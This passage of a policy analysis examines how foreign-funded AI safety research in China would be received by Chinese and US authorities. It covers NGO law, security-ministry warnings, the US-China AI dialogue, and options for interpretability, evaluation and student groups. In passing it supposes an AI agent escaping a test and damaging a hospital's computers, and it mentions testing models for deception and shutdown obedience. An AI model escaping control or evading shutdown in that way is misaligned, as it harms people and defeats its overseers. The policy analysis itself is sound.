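A women's legal aid centre in Beijing, founded by the lawyer Guo Jianmei in 1995, lost its protection in stages. It had received money from the Ford Foundation, an American philanthropy, and belonged to Peking University until the university ended the affiliation in 2010. The centre carried on under the name Zhongze until the authorities told it to close, which it did on 1 February 2016. China's first law against domestic violence, a cause the centre had promoted, came into force one month later.

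The authorities acted against foreign-funded groups even before the Overseas NGO Law took effect, so a safety project can't rely on correct paperwork alone to protect it.

### What the MSS warns the public about

The MSS now tells the public directly which foreign contacts to distrust, through an account it opened in 2023 on WeChat, China's main messaging service. Lingua Sinica's *Turtles for the Traitors* (2026) summarises China Digital Times's review of three years of the account's posts. China Digital Times, which tracks Chinese censorship, counted more than 30 everyday situations that the ministry had described as openings for foreign infiltration, including dating apps, study abroad and sea turtles fitted with sensors.

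Some of these posts describe activities close to ordinary research funding. In May 2024 the ministry accused two foreign organisations of stealing environmental data from nature reserves. *China's spy ministry raises alert over foreign NGO theft of 'environmental data'*, by Dang, describes one case in which a foreign university worked with a reserve's scientific managers, with support from a foreign NGO. In another, a foreign professor allegedly collected data under cover of academic cooperation. The ministry named nobody, so readers can't check whether these people were spies or ecologists who had a dispute with a local official.

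In June 2026 the MSS warned that foreign spies recruit people in China online with photography jobs and paid research assignments. Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (2026) explains the ministry's reasoning that scraps of public information can reveal secrets once someone collects and analyses them. A foreign funder who paid students to record how Chinese AI agents fail at trade fairs would closely fit this description, even if every failure happened in public.

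The post on "lying flat" is about ideas rather than data. On 28 April 2026 the Ministry of State Security (2026) said one foreign organisation had paid media outlets and think tanks to spread the idea that effort is useless, and another had paid influencers to make videos on the theme. It described young people as a key target and said the countries concerned were working hard themselves, with new economic laws and well-paid jobs for foreign talent. According to China Digital Times, the ministry had never before treated a social mood as a security threat.

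These posts are warnings and don't show how often anyone is punished. The Gates Foundation met its Chinese partners in the same month as the "lying flat" post. But university administrators also read the ministry's account, and they may refuse a foreign grant because it resembles something they saw there.

### What separated the welcome from the unwelcome

Matching a state goal helps a project, but it isn't enough. It helped Gates, which offered to reduce tuberculosis, and Energy Foundation China, which offered cleaner growth. It wasn't enough for Zhongze, which worked against domestic violence just as the legislature was passing a law against it, or for the labour groups, which often helped workers claim benefits they were already entitled to under Chinese law.

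Having a willing sponsor made more difference. The two American funders each had a national agency with a reason to keep them. Zhongze had a university as its sponsor for 15 years and closed less than six years after losing it. The university's decision to drop the centre may have been a sign that officials disapproved, so we can't say that a better sponsor would have saved it.

Political content matters too, although where the line falls depends on who asks for the work. Energy Foundation China can fund research on national policy under the NDRC's supervision. A lawyer who uses a court case to press for a policy change is also working on policy, but without an invitation from any ministry.

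Organising citizens was the most dangerous activity. The labour groups brought workers together against employers, and Dahlin's group connected lawyers who took cases against the state. The treatment of Marxist students in 2018 suggests that organising is dangerous even without foreign money. Students from several universities went to Guangdong to support factory workers who wanted a union, and police detained dozens of people that August, although the students were promoting the Party's official philosophy. Peking University's Marxist society then struggled to renew its registration because it could not find a faculty sponsor.

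These are only a few famous cases, and the Gates Foundation is too wealthy to be a good guide for a small donor. But the pattern is clear enough to apply to four kinds of safety project.

**Interpretability** research is the most similar to the drug discovery institute. It is technical, serves the official aim of controllable AI, and doesn't require organising citizens. A university or Shanghai's science commission could plausibly sponsor it. The government would usually ignore or adopt this work if the money were Chinese, and would probably tolerate it if the money were foreign and openly filed. But the findings can be politically sensitive. If a team showed where a Chinese model stores facts about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown that it refuses to output, the paper would be very hard to publish in China, even if the method were ordinary.

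**Model evaluation** also serves a state goal, and several official bodies already do it. A Chinese-funded team that tests public models for deception could hope that the state would adopt its work, especially if it shared its methods with those bodies. Foreign funding is more sensitive for evaluation than for interpretability because evaluators collect facts about particular companies' weaknesses. Publishing the results would be safer than sending a private report to a funder in California, which would look like the paid research tasks the MSS warned about. The state would probably restrict tests of unreleased models, or of AI systems that run power stations, if a foreign foundation paid for them.

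**Public advocacy for a pause** fails on almost every count. It opposes the leadership's demand for faster growth in AI, and no ministry has an obvious reason to sponsor it. A foreign-funded campaign would also closely fit the MSS's account of "lying flat", with American money paying Chinese think tanks and influencers to argue for less effort while American companies kept building. The government would most likely restrict the campaign, beginning by deleting posts and warning the Chinese partner. Senior scientists who aren't trying to mobilise the public have more room. Andrew Yao can sign a joint statement on the dangers of advanced AI, and a professor can recommend limits in a private report that a ministry requested.

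**Student groups** vary more than the other three. A university will probably tolerate eight students reading alignment papers with their professor, since that is a seminar. The risk rises when the group recruits at other universities, appoints organisers and pays them from abroad, because it is then a foreign-funded network of young people, whatever they read. A funder who wants more students in the field would do better to pay for a course that a university runs, and to let the university choose the teachers and students.

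### Is AI too strategic for these comparisons?

AI differs from tuberculosis treatment because Beijing competes with Washington over it. Beijing regards AI as a source of economic and military power, and has begun to control the money, people and technology involved. The NDRC, which has supervised an American climate foundation for years, reportedly told Chinese AI companies in 2026 to refuse American investors. An official there who approves of foreign grants for clean energy may see a foreign grant for AI as a security problem from the start.

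Some people who want more safety work in China fear that if a Western foundation suddenly sent millions of dollars to Chinese student groups, think tanks and testing organisations, officials would see the money as an attempt to slow China down and might then distrust AI safety as a whole. That distrust could extend to the work of Chinese professors who had never taken foreign money.

Beijing also counts energy as a matter of national security, yet an American foundation in that field has kept its office. AI's strategic importance also gives officials a reason to want research that keeps AI systems under control. The reported instruction to Moonshot and the other companies concerned investment, which can give a foreigner a share of a company and a claim on its technology. A grant for published research on an open model gives the funder neither. The companies could still take American money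 if the government approved it.

The comparison is weaker on timing. Energy Foundation China arrived in 1999 and Gates opened an office in 2007, so both had years to build trust before the security ministry began its public campaign. An AI safety funder would have to find its first sponsor now. Last year's 62 new offices show that newcomers can still set up in China, but if these offices resemble the earlier ones, many belong to trade bodies.

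The objection is strongest for work that depends on frontier companies. A foreign-funded team may need access to unreleased models, or to engineers whom the authorities have put on a travel list. Beijing now guards both closely, and health charities never needed anything similar. The health and climate cases are a better guide for a modest grant to a university that studies open models and publishes its findings. The fear of a wider backlash is also reasonable. It is a good argument against a large, sudden programme, but a weaker one against a few openly filed grants that a Chinese institution requested and partly funded.

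## How relations with the United States change the reception of safety work

Chinese officials judge a safety proposal partly by who makes it. A Tsinghua professor and an American AI company could propose identical tests for deceptive models and get very different responses. The Chinese government has agreed to discuss AI risks with the US government, but it rejected an American executive's call to slow down. The US government is suspicious too, so an American funder could get into trouble at home over a grant that the Chinese government would tolerate.

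### A first meeting in Geneva

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy in Joe Biden's White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing was unenthusiastic at first, partly because it resented American export controls. He thinks it changed its mind after realising that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside.

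Washington called the meeting "candid and constructive", and Beijing called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but the two sides raised different complaints. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to limits on chips. They issued no joint statement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, with the technical agencies in support. The newsletter infers that Beijing mainly wanted to steady the relationship, as it had once used climate talks to do, while Washington wanted to manage a security risk.

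Six months later, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office. Vice President JD Vance and other officials openly mocked AI safety, according to Gewirtz, so for a time the US government was the side that didn't want to talk.

### May 2026: Beijing announces a dialogue

In spring 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, withheld a model called Mythos from public release because hackers could have exploited it, and Washington changed its mind as a result of the model. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that he had heard conflicting accounts of the reaction in Beijing, with some officials treating Mythos as one more cybersecurity problem and others seeming badly shaken.

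Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House made no matching announcement at the time. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). But he also told Fox News that guardrails were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing.

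US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the US-China AI talks to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. The Chinese announcement didn't say what the talks would cover, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, though China's ambassador in Washington had suggested a "race to the top" on safety.

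Bessent's choice of subject may appeal less in Beijing than in Washington. In what he called a half-baked idea, Sheehan suggested that Chinese officials worry less than Americans about foreign terrorists with AI-designed weapons because they usually see the United States as the foreign threat. Gewirtz disagreed, saying the Party plans obsessively for worst cases and may have doubted that AI added much to existing weapons. If he is right, test results showing a real increase in danger could change officials' minds.

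### September 2026: one agreement with two names

The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. The published Chinese account, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), contains a single sentence on AI. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the session the two sides' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

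Trump and Xi then endorsed the dialogue during Xi's state visit to the United States. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
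| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Emergency contact | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the American name for the talks doesn't mean they are only about machines far beyond human ability. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but Beijing kept using "AI".

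The lack of a definition for "incident" matters more. Suppose an AI agent built in Hangzhou escapes from a test and damages a hospital's computers in Ohio. Neither the White House fact sheet nor the Chinese text specifies whether that would count as an incident, or what Beijing would have to tell Washington. A laboratory that discovered the escape would therefore not know whether its report might end up in a diplomatic exchange.

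### November 2026: "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but without defining it.

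Bessent gave more detail the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But this is an American official's description on television, and no joint text has appeared to show whether Beijing understood the promise the same way.

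Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi asked for AI to stay under human control. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

So the two governments have held the dialogue at least once, in September. Neither appears to have announced the separate November exchange. It may have happened in private, or officials may be counting the Shenzhen meeting as that exchange. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

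### Why Beijing rejected a slowdown

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would need China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

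Amodei had also said that he wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", and he still supported controls on chip exports to China. A Chinese official would almost certainly notice that the man asking China to slow down also wanted it to stay behind and favoured denying it the equipment to catch up.

How a slowdown affects the country that is behind depends on the form the slowdown takes. Suppose the best Chinese laboratory is nine months behind the best American one. If both stop training for six months, they restart nine months apart, and the Chinese laboratory has lost half a year in which it might have narrowed the gap. If the two countries instead agree on a maximum level of capability, the American laboratory reaches it first and waits, and the Chinese laboratory catches up. Beijing could find the second arrangement attractive. Amodei's proposal sounded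 like the first because he said he wanted a large lead.

Any slowdown would also conflict with the leadership's drive for growth. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told reporters that China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and would not put it at risk after years of narrowing the gap. Beijing would also need a way to check that American companies had stopped. The American government had made no offer, and Trump had called fears of human extinction from AI a "hoax" that same month.

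Beijing objected to the terms of Amodei's proposal more than to its warnings of danger. Framework 3.0, which came out the same month, covers autonomous agents and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. A Beijing professor can therefore study how self-improving systems might escape control, but if she circulates Amodei's proposal for signatures, she is taking a side in a dispute between her government and a foreign company.

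### Why testing is easier to discuss

An agreement to compare testing methods doesn't require either country to give up a model or a chip. It could also help China directly. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies test for frontier risks far less thoroughly than American ones. He thinks this is partly because the compliance work the government already requires leaves them little capacity for voluntary tests.

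Several Chinese scholars suggested this kind of exchange around the time of the May summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University dismissed a sweeping cooperation framework as unrealistic and proposed technical exchanges on evaluation, rehearsals for an AI accident, and a shared vocabulary for risks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested exchanges on incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. She insisted that both sides contribute, and said China would not accept being drawn into review systems "defined unilaterally by the US".

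An American group that asks a Chinese laboratory to run the group's own test and report the results is proposing an inspection. The project looks much more like ordinary science if the group invites the laboratory to help design the test and both run it on open models from both countries.

Even so, some testing knowledge is dangerous to share. Sheehan pointed out that people who learn to test for an ability may also learn to build it. A set of 500 exercises that measures how well a model finds software flaws could also train a model to find them. Sheehan thinks the two sides can still exchange fairly general information about how they test. Asia Society sees nuclear, biological and radiological risks as a promising early subject for official exchange, because neither country wants such weapons to spread. But the American government evaluates models for nuclear risks in a top secret setting,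 so a private project could not expect to join that work.

The identity of the proposer would matter even for a harmless test. Take one that checks whether an AI agent obeys an order to shut down:

| Who proposes it | What an official in Beijing might think | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| A Tsinghua professor, through TC260 | She is helping with a standard that the CAC already wants. | Adoption |
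| Britain's AI Security Institute, through CnAISDA | This is normal contact between counterparts. | A workshop, and perhaps shared software |
| The US government, through the official dialogue | Washington wants something, so Beijing can ask for something back. | Slow negotiation |
| A foundation whose main donor works at an American AI company | The company may be collecting information on its Chinese rivals. | Tolerance at best, with questions about the donor |
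| An American AI company, as part of a joint slowdown | A rival is trying to protect its lead. | Rejection |

### The trouble with American laboratories as partners

Chinese experts take Anthropic's technical work seriously. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, used Mythos as an example of how fast AI capabilities and their risks were growing.

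Anthropic's politics put off some people a safety project might want to recruit. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who had worked on Claude, moved to Google DeepMind in 2025 and gave Anthropic's hostile statements about China as one of his reasons. Yao is only one researcher, and he had been willing to join the company. But a graduate in Beijing who wants to work on interpretability might hesitate to take a fellowship with Anthropic's name on it, and she would also have to explain it to later employers.

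American accusations have deepened the distrust. In 2026 the White House alleged that groups based mainly in China were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training a model on another model's answers. Fudan University's AI governance centre describes this allegation and also reports Chinese fears that American chips might contain backdoors. In November Bessent said "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks.

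A safety team could come under both of these suspicions. If it collected 100,000 answers from Claude to study when the model deceives people, Anthropic could suspect distillation, and the MSS could suspect the laboratory of sending Chinese data abroad through an unauthorised service. The team would find it easier to study an open model that it can run on its own computers.

A funder with links to an American laboratory can reduce the problem but not remove it. It could keep the laboratory's staff out of grant decisions, let the Chinese university own and publish the results, and disclose where its money came from.

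### Safety work under a Chinese-led organisation

Beijing has also been building an alternative to American leadership. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, a year before its launch in Shanghai. China still wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. When a reporter asked in September whether a dialogue with Washington would be enough, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated that position and said China would pursue talks with the United States alongside the UN process, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

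A Chinese-led body has practical advantages for Beijing. China can help choose the subjects, so that safety discussions include poorer countries' access to AI. It can invite experts it trusts and take credit for the results. It avoids the situation Cai warned about, in which Chinese institutions answer to standards written in Washington. Cai also argued that global AI governance can't be a closed club of a few technological powers.

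The organisation might suit some safety projects very well. A Shanghai laboratory could write a manual on testing AI agents for regulators in Pakistan and Brazil, and Chinese officials could present it as a contribution to the developing world. They would have more trouble doing so if the manual carried the logo of a San Francisco foundation. It is unclear whether the new organisation will pay for research at all. Researchers working under it might also be unable to study some subjects, such as police use of AI in member countries.

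American officials dislike this kind of project for the same reason that Chinese officials like it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An American foundation that supported the Shanghai manual could please its Chinese partner but have to defend the grant in Washington.

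### What Washington can do to an American funder

American law makes it riskier to give Chinese researchers equipment or computing access than to give them money. Export rules generally don't cover published research or software that anyone can download, so a cash grant for papers on an open Chinese model raises few problems. But the November chip restrictions cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A foundation that gave a Beijing laboratory time on advanced American chips in Malaysia could therefore fall under the new rules.

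Access to American models can also be a legal problem. Asia Society reports that in mid-2026 the US government used export-control law to bar "foreign nationals" from using Anthropic's Fable 5. Under an order like that, an American professor could break the law by letting a Chinese colleague run their joint experiment on the model.

The partner that gives a project the most protection in Beijing may also be the one that American rules make hardest to support. In March 2025 the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had hosted the scientists' dialogue in Beijing a year earlier, to its Entity List. The list restricts exports of American technology to the organisations on it, so sending the academy software or equipment could require a licence. A listing doesn't by itself forbid a gift of money, but a foundation's lawyers might advise against one anyway.

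Even legal grants carry political risk. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the new head of the government's AI testing centre after four days because he had once worked at Anthropic. The Straits Times journalist Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, resigned in November over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. Neither case involved a grant, but both show how quickly a connection can end a career in this field. Campaigners have already attacked Energy Foundation China for working under a Chinese ministry, and AI is a more sensitive subject than clean energy.

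American philanthropy is still active in this area. In May 2026 ChinaTalk advertised jobs for grantmakers with a China background at Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and said the funder was set to support more work on the United States, China and AI. Much of that money could go to researchers in Washington or London who study China, which would avoid the Overseas NGO Law and most of the American risks but do little to pay for alignment research in Beijing.

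### Do the official talks help private projects?

The talks make the subject safer to raise. A university administrator who receives a proposal on AI incidents can now point out that Xi has agreed to discuss them with an American president. The scholars' suggestions also include projects that a small team could take on without access to secrets, such as a shared glossary of risks or a rehearsal of an accident involving an AI agent.

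But the dialogue gives private groups no formal role, and the governments may want to keep the most useful material to themselves. Before the incident channel existed, a researcher at a Shanghai laboratory could have told a colleague in London about an agent that had escaped from a test. Once diplomats handle such events, the laboratory's managers may insist on asking a ministry first. Researchers could find it harder to discuss real failures with foreigners, even as their governments discuss them more.

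The setting also makes the talks fragile. Diplomats led them for China in 2024, but the first session in 2026 was part of trade negotiations that also covered tariffs and farm goods. A vice premier has more power to act than a foreign ministry department, but a dispute over soybeans could now delay a meeting about AI accidents. Asia Society doubts that the dialogue will last unless both governments build agencies that can evaluate models and act on the results. A project could lose its Chinese host when relations cool if the host agreed to it only because relations were warm.

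Chinese safety research has so far not depended on talks between the Chinese and US governments. The two governments held no formal discussions of AI risk between May 2024 and May 2026, but the Chinese field grew rapidly during that time, and Chinese and Western scientists continued to meet privately.

Official talks will probably most help institutions that already have a state role, such as CnAISDA, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, because ministries will need experts to prepare for meetings and test what the other side proposes. A private group could benefit by working for one of these institutions. The talks give a foreign funder a reason to support work on testing methods rather than on a slowdown in AI development, but the funder still needs a Chinese host and a police filing.
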